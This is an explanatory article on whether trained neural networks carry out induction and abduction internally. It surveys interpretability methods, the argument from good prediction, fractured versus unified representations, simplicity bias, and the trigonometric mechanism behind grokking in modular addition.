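# Do neural networks learn to infer? Induction and abduction inside trained networks, and what interpretability shows

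## What counts as inference inside a network, and how researchers look for it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a procedure compares the network's outputs with the correct ones and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Because only the outputs are scored, a network that has merely stored an answer can do as well in training as one that works it out, and the two may be hard to tell apart from the outside. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks to find out how they arrive at their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes networks as learning parameters that implement algorithms, which developers do not design and almost never understand.

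Some of those algorithms might be ways of reasoning, such as generalising from examples or finding an explanation for something odd. Whether they count as reasoning depends partly on how we define it.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

The usual division of inference into deduction, induction and abduction goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who illustrated it with beans in a bag. Corfield's *deduction, induction, abduction* presents the example as three arguments that rearrange the same three sentences.

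Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. For example, if all the beans in a bag are white and these beans are from that bag, then these beans are white.

Induction is inferring a general rule, or the next case, from observed cases. For example, if every bean drawn from a bag so far has been white, one might infer that all the beans in the bag are white, or only that the next one will be. The second inference is closer to what a language model does. Either conclusion can be false, because there may still be a black bean in the bag.

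Abduction means generating candidate explanations of an observation and choosing the best one. For example, if some beans are white and all the beans in a bag are white, we can infer that the beans probably came from that bag. But a second bag of white beans in the next room would explain the observation just as well.

*Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey by Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), divides abduction into two stages. Hypothesis generation produces the candidates (this bag, the other bag, a spilled delivery), and hypothesis selection picks among them by standards such as simplicity, coherence and predictive power. Peirce sometimes described abduction as forming a hypothesis and sometimes as choosing one. Gilbert Harman's 1965 account of "inference to the best explanation" concentrated on choosing, and Peter Lipton later combined the two. The distinction matters for testing machines because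 a multiple-choice question supplies the candidates and so tests only selection.

There are also different kinds of hypothesis generation. A doctor who sees high blood pressure late in pregnancy and suspects preeclampsia is retrieving a known disease. Corfield, following Lorenzo Magnani, calls abduction "creative" only when nobody yet knows what type of thing the explanation might be.

### Inference during training and inference afterwards

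Two people who disagree about whether neural networks perform induction may be talking about different moments in a network's life.

Training-time induction is the generalising that the training procedure does as it adjusts the weights to data. Corfield describes a learner as searching a space of parameters *P* for a value *p* that makes the function *f*(*p*, –), from inputs *A* to outputs *B*, the best by some criterion. This search is inductive because it starts from observed cases and ends with a function that also covers unobserved ones. Corfield also counts choosing parameters to account for data as abduction, so the distinction between the two is not sharp. Run-time inference is the inference that the trained network performs on its input while its weights stay fixed.

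A system can be produced by inference in training without performing inference at run time. Suppose someone fits the line price = *a* × area + *b* to the sale prices of a thousand houses. The fitting generalises from cases, but the finished formula only multiplies by one number and adds another. Its input contains no cases to generalise from, and it would give the same answers if the market crashed. A much bigger formula could work the same way. Some theorists argue that good enough prediction requires run-time inference, taking as their model Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that weighs every computable explanation of its data. The step from prediction to run-time inference needs an argument, though, because the straight line predicts prices without it.

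*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on an artificial task with two cues. Under one cue, the right answer was whatever symbol had followed the query symbol earlier in the prompt. Under the other, the network had to ignore the prompt and answer from a symbol-to-symbol mapping memorised in training. Only the first rule draws on evidence in the input. Disabling parts of the networks showed that in six of the trained models the two rules relied on different groups of components. So the distinction can correspond to a physical difference inside a network, at least when the task forces one.

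### How a transformer computes

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, which is the vector at each text position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each component computes an output from the stream, and the network replaces the vector *x* at a position with *x* + output.

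Two kinds of component add to the residual stream. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within one position, and attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. A head gives every available position a score, roughly *q*ᵀ*Wk*, where *q* is the residual stream at the current position, *k* is the stream at the candidate position, and *W* is a grid of the head's weights. It then converts the scores into shares that add up to one and copies a mixture of information from the positions in those proportions. If a prompt mentions the colour of the beans early on, attention carries that fact to the later position where the network uses it.

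After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The training loss for next-token prediction is *L* = −log(probability given to the token that actually came next), averaged over a large amount of text, with no separate term for reasoning. Gradient descent updates the weights θ by the rule θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ), where ∇*L* is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is a small step size.

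After training, a network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, but its activations, the numbers it computes internally for a particular input, change. Researchers use "feature" to mean a pattern of activation that represents an identifiable concept, and "circuit" to mean a set of connected components or features that together carry out a task.

### Four tests for an inferential mechanism

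An inferential mechanism is an internal process that represents evidence, derives a conclusion from it using an operation that also works on other content, and uses that conclusion to produce the output. A process can fail any part of this definition while meeting the others, so showing that a network infers requires answering four questions.

1. Does the network represent the evidence and the conclusion? If it has concluded that the beans came from the bag, some pattern in its activations should correspond to that conclusion.
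2. Do those representations cause the output? A pattern can be present and idle. If it matters, changing it should change the answer in the way the hypothesis predicts.
3. Does the operation work on arbitrary content? Whatever handles beans in a bag should also handle marbles in a jar, or invented words in place of both.
4. Does it hold off-distribution, on inputs that differ systematically from the training data? Shortcuts tend to fail here. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, a method that works until somebody photographs a fish in the sea.

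Behaviour alone gives evidence about content and about unfamiliar inputs, but studying representation and causation requires access to the network's internals. Failure on unfamiliar inputs can be hard to interpret, because a network might be able to reason properly from a fact but unable to extract that fact from the input.

### Probing, ablation and patching

Researchers use probing to find out what a network represents. They record its activations over many inputs and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict a property of the input from those activations, such as whether the beans in the text are white. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

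Ablation removes a component's contribution, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. A drop in performance shows that the network was relying on the component, but not what the component computes. The network may also normally use a component whose removal causes no drop, because a redundant pathway can take over.

Activation patching, a more delicate method, replaces an activation with one from another input to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. For example, the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" naturally continues with "Mary". In a corrupted copy, Mary does the giving and the continuation becomes "John". The researcher runs the network on both prompts, stores the activations, and runs it again with one component's activation swapped. If putting the corrupted activation into the original run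 makes the answer wrong, the component was necessary for that answer. If putting the original activation into the corrupted run restores "Mary", the component was sufficient, given everything else in that run. Patching can therefore prove that a component carries the difference between two prompts, but not that it does the same job in untested prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues add that the choice of corrupted input or replacement value can change which circuit a researcher identifies.

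### Attribution graphs and what they leave out

The three methods so far work best when a researcher already has a guess to test. Attribution graphs help researchers form that guess by mapping, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

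Individual neurons in a language model tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor units of explanation. The team therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder to stand in for the model's MLP layers. It has 30 million features, only a few of which are active on any prompt. The transcoder and the original model's attention patterns together form a "replacement model". "Error nodes", which nobody can interpret, make up the difference where the transcoder fails to reproduce the original activations. The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later ones, pruned the weak links, and grouped related features by hand.

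A graph made this way describes the replacement model, so it can suggest but not prove a mechanism in the original. The team tested the suggested mechanisms by suppressing or injecting features in Haiku itself and observing the output. They fixed the feature labels and groupings before measuring the results.

Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as existence proofs and as a biased sample. That seems right, because a graph plus a successful intervention is good evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but very little evidence about how often the model uses it.

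The original method also took attention patterns as given, without explaining how the model computed them, so a graph could show that information had moved from one position to another but not why. For example, the team asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph ran from the letter B in the list of options to the answer B, but it didn't show how the model picked out 1945.

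*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled much of this gap a few months later. An attention score is a product of two vectors, and each vector is approximately a sum of features, so researchers can expand the score into contributions from pairs of features. On the war question, the expansion showed that certain heads gave higher attention scores to positions where "correct answer" features were active. The team tested this by weakening those features on option B and adding them to the wrong options. Error nodes still hid much of how the "correct answer" features arose. In April 2026, the platform Neuronpedia announced circuit tracing with attention on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, so attribution graphs no longer have to leave out attention as the earlier 2025 method did.

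A deeper worry is that the stand-in may produce the right outputs through a different computation. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a simple transcoder to imitate a function that takes absolute values. When one data point was repeated often enough in the training data, the transcoder memorised it by developing a feature dedicated to that point, although the original function handles it like any other.

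*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes how a cross-layer transcoder can leave out an inference step that the network performs. The researchers set a small network's weights by hand so that it computed "(*a* differs from *b*) and (*c* differs from *d*)" in two steps, first the two comparisons and then their conjunction. With enough pressure to use few features, the transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. But according to the longer write-up of the experiment, it did so with eight features that worked as a one-step lookup table, omitting the intermediate comparisons. The evidence from real models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders trained to work one layer at a time did not show this pattern.

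Both toy cases err towards lookup. If that holds generally, a graph without intermediate steps is weak evidence that a model merely recalls its answer. An intermediate step in the graph is stronger evidence of inference when intervention in the original model confirms it.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a perfect score on the causal tests may not settle which mechanism a network uses. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to check its possible circuits exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in more than one way, such as "*a* or *b*, but not both" and "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*".

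The team first looked for circuits and then tried to interpret them. They found 85 circuits that each perfectly reproduced the network's behaviour on its own. On average, a circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. The team then started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match had to be causal, meaning that intervening on the neurons had the same effect as intervening on the corresponding step of the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

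A network with only two binary inputs may allow unusually many rival explanations, since there are so few cases on which they could disagree. The number of explanations did fall when a network had to learn up to four logic gates at once, but it rose when the networks were made larger. As the width of the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The final layers of a bigger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can run the exhaustive search on a language model, so the severity of the problem there is unknown.

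Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation of a network may not need to be unique if it lets researchers predict and control the network's behaviour well enough. This only sometimes helps in deciding whether a network infers. If two rival accounts agree that the network computes an intermediate conclusion and differ only over which neurons hold it, both support the claim of inference. If one account has an intermediate conclusion and the other has a lookup table, researchers must choose between them to decide whether the network infers. Testing the network on unfamiliar inputs can separate those two accounts, provided that they predict different outputs for some of those inputs.

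### How the dataset shapes the circuit

To find a circuit in a language model, researchers usually write many prompts for one task, score every connection by its effect on the output, average the scores, and keep the top-ranked connections. Averaging assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption by comparing circuits for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. Prompts from different templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other.

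However, circuits with different connections can still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a single copying task, varying only how common the tokens were in the training text. Some connections seemed specialised for rare or common tokens, but they also helped when the team tested each circuit on the other kinds of token. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

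A better test is whether a circuit found on one set of prompts still works on another. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) ran this test on four tasks and three models. It measured a circuit's faithfulness as (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty)), where *m* is the margin by which the right answer beats a wrong one and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model.

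Researchers first combined addition with an unrelated task, entity binding (recalling which object is in which box), in one dataset. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit from the mixed dataset scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, so high faithfulness does not show that a circuit is one mechanism.

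Rai and colleagues then wrote variants of each task that changed the syntax, complexity or subject matter without changing the task itself. "Indirect object" in the table stands for the sentences about Mary and John.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
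| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Shared connections did not predict these outcomes well. Median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions and 0.54 for pairs that succeeded in both. One-way transfer is ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only share parts. The difference in scores can still be large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Sequence completion, in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt, was the only task where every circuit transferred to every variant the team paired it with.

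## The argument that good prediction brings the right inferential mechanisms

Training scores a network's predictions and nothing else. Many researchers nevertheless expect it to produce reasoning, because they think that prediction beyond a certain quality is impossible without it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The data come from processes that follow rules.
2. The best predictor of such data must capture those rules.
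3. Training selects better predictors over worse ones.
4. So enough training gives a network the mechanisms that inference needs.

Some of these rules are rules of inference. For example, a doctor's case report describes a patient's symptoms and then names a disease. A model that predicts case reports well must name the right disease, and working out the diagnosis looks like the surest way to do that.

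The argument owes much of its appeal to an idealised predictor that provably learns any rule a computer could follow.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about where some data came from. His method discards programs that fail to reproduce the data so far and gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits. It then predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote of the remaining programs.

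Suppose the data so far are 0101010 and only two programs reproduce them. One is 5 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 forever. The other is 12 bits long and prints 0101010 followed by endless zeros. Real programs would be longer. Their weights are 2^−5 = 1/32 and 2^−12 = 1/4,096, so the shorter program has 2^7 = 128 times the weight. The predictor therefore predicts that the next symbol is 1 with probability 128/129, or about 99.2%. If the next symbol is 0 instead, the 5-bit program no longer fits the data, and the predictor uses only the 12-bit program.

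The predictor performs abduction by brute force. It lists every program to generate candidate explanations and weights each one according to its length, but it keeps all those that fit the data instead of choosing the best.

The predictor gives a whole sequence *x* the probability *M*(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*), summed over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*. Every term is positive, so if a 5-bit program generates the data, *M*(*x*) is at least 2^−5. The total loss, −log₂ *M*(*x*), is then at most 5 bits, even over a million symbols, which guarantees that the predictor makes only a few serious mistakes.

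No computer can run Solomonoff induction. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can run that predictor and always output the symbol the predictor gave the lower probability. Even restricted versions of Solomonoff's method take exponentially long. A neural network can therefore at best approximate Solomonoff induction, and whether it does is an empirical question.

### Deep learning as program synthesis

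Supporters of the program synthesis hypothesis think that deep learning works because it does something similar with less computation. On this view, gradient descent tends to find simple programs that explain the data, without ever listing the possible programs. The idea is common at the leading AI laboratories, though not generally accepted in machine learning.

A solution counts as a program, in this sense, if it combines simple pieces that each take only a few inputs, as logic gates do. The limit on inputs matters because a piece that took the whole input could just be a lookup table.

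The most direct evidence comes from studies of the mechanisms inside trained networks. Researchers found an exact trigonometric procedure in a small transformer trained to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, researchers traced a car detector back to detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Some of the edge detectors that fed into the wheel detectors also helped the network recognise faces and buildings.

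The number of parameters networks need provides indirect evidence too. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of *d* inputs to within an error of ε, any continuous method needs at least roughly ε^(−*d*/*r*) parameters, where *r* measures how smooth the function is. With ε = 0.1, *r* = 2 and only 20 inputs, that is 10 billion parameters, and a photograph can have a million inputs. Networks classify photographs with far fewer parameters than this, so the functions they learn can't be arbitrary. Theorems about depth suggest what structure these functions might have. Deep networks can compactly represent some functions that shallow networks can represent only at exponential size, and such functions tend to break down into a sequence of steps, as programs do.

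Experiments with random labels also support this view. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that an image classifier that generalised well from correctly labelled photographs could also memorise the same photographs with random labels. The network had the same capacity in both cases, so capacity alone can't explain why it generalised from the correct labels. A preference for simple programs would explain it, since a fairly short program might be able to identify cats, while reproducing random labels requires a long list.

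The indirect evidence shows that real data have structure and that networks use some of it, but not that they use the right rule. The image models that identified fish by the fishermen's fingers also used real structure in their data, but they had learned the wrong rule.

Supporters of the hypothesis acknowledge large gaps in it. Researchers have cleanly decoded only a few networks, most of them small. Nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights, where a network that runs one program can be changed gradually into a network that runs another, with no point at which the program changes. Nobody can explain how gradient descent, which only follows the local slope of the loss, would favour short programs, or how it would find them quickly when every known general method of searching for them is so slow.

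Supporters defend the hypothesis by comparing messy networks to a chip running Atari games. Neuroscientists who probed the chip's transistors one at a time would see a mess, even though the chip runs a program. The comparison is a fair warning about the tools, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because any mess might be a program that nobody has learned to read.

### Several predictors can tie for best

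The claim that the best predictor must capture the rule holds only if the data single out one rule. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives a simple counterexample. Between −1 and 1, the function *y* = |*x*| is identical to a triangle wave that repeats every two units, but at *x* = 2 the absolute value is 2 and the wave is 0. Data between −1 and 1 can't distinguish the two functions, however much there is. Both are tidy rules, so a general preference for rules over memorisation wouldn't distinguish them either.

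Two networks can also give the same outputs on all the data but work differently inside. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between observation and intervention, since two representations may match on everything observed but differ once somebody changes part of the system.

A network may also store the results of inference without learning the procedure. If case reports that mention high blood pressure late in pregnancy usually go on to mention preeclampsia, a learned association between the two is enough to predict the diagnosis the doctors had already made. But memorisation can't cover every addition problem. There are only 8,100 ways to pair one two-digit number with another, but about 8 × 10^19 ways to pair ten-digit numbers, which is too many for any network to store. However, the loss depends only on the sums that appear in the data, and a collection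 of partial rules might handle most of them. Similarly, a network trained on planetary orbits can predict them well without having found the law of gravity.

Limited depth may push a network towards such approximations. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't follow a rule in a single pass if the rule needs more successive steps than those layers can carry out. The best predictor the network can implement may then be a patchwork of approximations, even when the best predictor overall is a short program.

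### Training may do all the inducing

Even if training finds the right rule, the trained network might only apply it, as the house-price formula does. In the 0101010 example, the weighing of hypotheses happened outside the 5-bit program, which only alternates two symbols. If training corresponds to the weighing and the trained network to the winning program, then the comparison with Solomonoff supports the claim that induction happens during training, but not that the network infers when it runs.

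The philosopher Pietsch, in *Nothing New Under the Sun*, describes language models in much this way. On this account, training infers a vast number of probabilistic laws from text, each relating a combination of input tokens to probabilities for the next one. For example, in a sentence about translation, "dog" and "German" together make "Hund" a likely next word. A single unit can detect that combination by computing max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), where each *x* is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. The result is 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise. Once training has set the weights, calculating the next token's probabilities takes only arithmetic, so Pietsch calls this calculation "strictly speaking a deductive step" but regards the whole process, including training, as inductive.

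But a calculation whose steps are all deductive can still perform an induction. A computer that weighed the 5-bit program against the 12-bit one would also be doing arithmetic, and every step would follow with certainty from the one before. Its conclusion that a 1 probably comes next would still be an induction from seven symbols. Whether a calculation is inductive depends on whether its input contains cases and whether it generalises from them.

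Predicting some text does seem to require inference. A story may give a character an invented name, or a table may follow a format its author made up. The network's weights can't hold a regularity that exists only in one new document, so the network must pick it up from the prompt to predict that document well. The argument from prediction is much stronger here than it is for facts that recur throughout the training data. It still doesn't establish how general the resulting mechanism must be, because copying an invented name from earlier in the story requires a much simpler mechanism than inferring an unfamiliar rule.

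### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) make the most developed case against expecting good prediction to bring the right mechanisms, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They propose that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to develop fractured entangled representations. "Fractured" means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one for counting bricks and another for counting apples. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent affect each other, so that the kind of object changes the count. The ideal they contrast this with is a unified factored representation, in which each concept has a single mechanism and independent concepts don't interfere with each other.

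Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from two networks that draw a picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which of 15 pictures would be the parents of the next generation. Each picture there is drawn by a small neural network that turns a pixel's coordinates into its colour. To make the second network, the researchers converted the first into a standard layered form, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look the same. Because the inputs are the points of an image, the researchers could display what every neuron in each network computes over all possible inputs.

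In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and lasts through the later ones. The trained copy shows no symmetry until its output layer, which suggests that it draws the two halves of the skull separately. Varying single weights in the bred network could open the mouth or make an eye wink, while varying weights in the copy distorted the picture incoherently.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the copy has the same tidy features but spreads them over many neurons. They looked at combinations of neurons and moved the weights in random directions, and the difference remained.

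Lehman and Stanley found one practical reason the internals matter even when the picture is perfect. They built networks by hand that compute |*x*| with a single mechanism for both sides, and compared them with networks that had learned the same function by gradient descent. They trained both kinds repeatedly on a slightly different slope and then the original one, using only positive values of *x*. The hand-built networks stayed far more accurate on negative values. This advantage depended on the changes being small, since a large enough jump in slope could break the hand-built networks too.

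The cause of the fracturing is less clear. Kumar and colleagues don't attribute it to gradient descent alone. In an earlier experiment, networks evolved to match a particular Picbreeder image had more neurons and connections than the originals. They suspect that the order of discovery matters, because the skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a face. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which AI models chose the images instead of people. One skull network from the rerun was less fractured than the gradient-trained one, but its parts didn't neatly control features such as the mouth and eyes.

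Architecture also seems to matter. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained similar image networks by gradient descent and varied the number of layers by up to three in either direction. They nudged one weight at a time and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The share of non-zero weights that passed this test peaked at a particular depth for each picture and dropped quickly on either side. An extra layer could in principle just pass its input along, so the fact that deeper networks also did worse suggests that the difficulty lies in what training finds. The test is crude because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes. The tidier networks also appeared only after the team repeatedly removed near-duplicate neurons, which cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343.

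Gradient descent can produce more regular internal structure when training also rewards regularity. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations. Training rewards the first network for correct outputs and for activations regular enough to reconstruct. On a butterfly image from Picbreeder, this made the internals visibly more regular while leaving the output nearly identical. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with this extra reward typically reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems in about a twelfth of the usual number of training steps. So open-ended breeding may not be necessary for tidy mechanisms, but the ordinary loss did little to favor them early in training.

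There is much less evidence from language models. Kumar and colleagues told GPT-3 that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it gave the correct total of 9 in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues concede that more examples may have unified its counting, perhaps through something like grokking, the delayed switch from memorising to generalising seen in some small networks. Or its counting may still be piecemeal, but with fewer gaps. As the skull example shows, we can't tell which from correct answers alone.

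### The simplicity-bias reply

The usual reply to such pessimism is that networks have a built-in bias towards simple solutions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argued that far more settings of the weights produce simple functions than complex ones. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened this bias to test whether it explains generalisation.

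They studied functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function each draw produced. They measured a function's complexity *K* by how much a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs. The probability of drawing a function *f* was at most roughly 2^(−*aK*(*f*)+*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1, making a function 10 bits simpler raises this upper limit about a thousandfold.

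This resembles Solomonoff's weighting, even though no one put simplicity into the loss. The preference for simplicity has to be that steep to be useful, because the number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. With a weaker preference, the many complex functions would together outweigh the few simple ones.

The researchers next trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than chance on the other inputs. Networks with the normal bias did well when the target function was simple. When the researchers weakened the bias by starting from much larger random weights, the networks generalised significantly worse on simple targets. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex targets. This is good evidence that the bias helps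 to cause generalisation, although larger starting weights could affect training in other ways.

An earlier version of the work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), adds that gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as random sampling would if one kept only the samples that fit the training data. That would partly explain how a local search can favour simplicity. The search may be more likely to reach simple functions because they take up more of the parameter space.

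The reply has two weaknesses as a defence of inferential mechanisms. First, Mingard and colleagues measured the simplicity of functions from inputs to outputs. The two skull networks compute nearly the same function, so a bias towards simple functions can't explain why only one is orderly inside. Second, even a preference for short programs might not produce the right parts. Kumar and colleagues point out that the most compressed way to draw one skull may have no separate control for the jaw.

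Second, the simplest function that fits the data may be a shortcut. With the normal bias, the function that Mingard and colleagues' networks found most often was typically simpler than the target. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that a very simple solution that seems to work probably relies on something superficial in the data, because problems that took evolution millions of years to solve are unlikely to have trivial solutions.

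### What each hypothesis predicts

The two hypotheses are compatible, since a network can compute a simple function in a messy way. But they lead to different expectations about how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs and what researchers will find inside it.

If simplicity bias is the main influence, a network should generalise correctly whenever the true rule is the simplest function that fits its training data, and learn a shortcut when that is simpler. Varied training data should then help by ruling out shortcuts. Errors should also be systematic, because the network is following some other simple rule, and an experimenter who guesses that rule should be able to predict them.

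Fractured representations should produce less consistent results. Kumar and colleagues expect the most trouble where training examples are sparse, even if the true rule is simple and the network follows it perfectly elsewhere. Changing the subject matter while keeping the logic the same should sometimes make the answer wrong, as happened when GPT-3 was given a question about chickens. Inside the network, different components should perform the same operation for different contents. Disabling one component should then impair the operation for only some contents, and perhaps impair an unrelated ability too.

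Addition separates these predictions fairly well because its rule is short and is the same for all numbers. If the simplicity bias is strong enough, a network trained on sufficiently varied examples should learn to add any numbers correctly. A fractured network might get most of the same sums right but use different components for different ranges of numbers.

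## Addition: an exact rule in small networks, a patchwork in language models

Researchers have looked for the mechanism of addition in small networks trained only to add and in language models that learned it from ordinary text. The small networks learned a rule that works for every pair of numbers they can take as input. The language models add short numbers well, but their methods are messier, and researchers disagree about how to describe them.

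### Grokking

The small networks do modular addition, in which sums start again from 0 when they reach some number *n*, like hours on a clock. Modulo 113, for example, 60 + 70 = 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. They used 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems for training and tested the network on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 41 comes after 40.

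The network soon got every training problem right but did badly on unseen ones, which means it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on the unseen problems stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022.

### Adding by turning around a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network had learned. It adds two numbers *a* and *b* as follows:

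1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/113, which the network represents by the cosine and sine of that angle.
2. It combines the two points into the point for *a* + *b*, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. It gives every candidate answer *c* a score proportional to cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.
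4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

At frequency 1, each number is 360/113 ≈ 3.19 degrees further around the circle than the last. To add 32 and 41, the network adds their angles, about 101.9 and 130.6 degrees, to get about 232.6 degrees, which is the position of 73. Sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically because a full turn ends where it began.

A single frequency would be a poor basis for choosing an answer, though. At frequency 1, the correct answer, 73, scores cos(0) = 1, but 74 scores cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.998, so a little noise could reverse their order. Higher frequencies separate neighbouring numbers more. At frequency 14, they are about 45 degrees apart, and 74 scores only 0.71.

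The network relied on frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, 73 would score 5. The score for 74 would be 0.71 − 0.37 − 0.65 − 0.69 − 0.97 = −1.97. The next-highest scores would be about 2.6, for 57 and 89, because all five waves peak together only at the right answer.

### Evidence that the network uses the rule

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss. Keeping only those five cut the loss by 70%, which suggests the rest was noise.

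Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed a simple trigonometric formula in one frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. The output weights read almost entirely from ten directions in the MLP layer, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Deleting those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from guessing at random among the 113 answers.

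Because the team knew the five frequencies, they could test when the network began to use them. At points throughout training, they removed the frequencies and measured the loss on the training problems, which should hardly change if the network is recalling stored answers. For the first 1,400 passes, removing them made little difference. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it raised the loss more and more, although the loss on unseen problems barely moved. The network was therefore learning the rule long before its accuracy on unseen problems jumped, which happened only in the next stage, as it lost its memorised answers.

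Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. The circular rule needs smaller weights than the memorised table to give the same answers, so weight decay favours it. Their networks didn't grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and with enough training data there was no delay. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) also treats grokking as a competition between two families of circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, and hypothesises that no other family matters much to the loss on this task.

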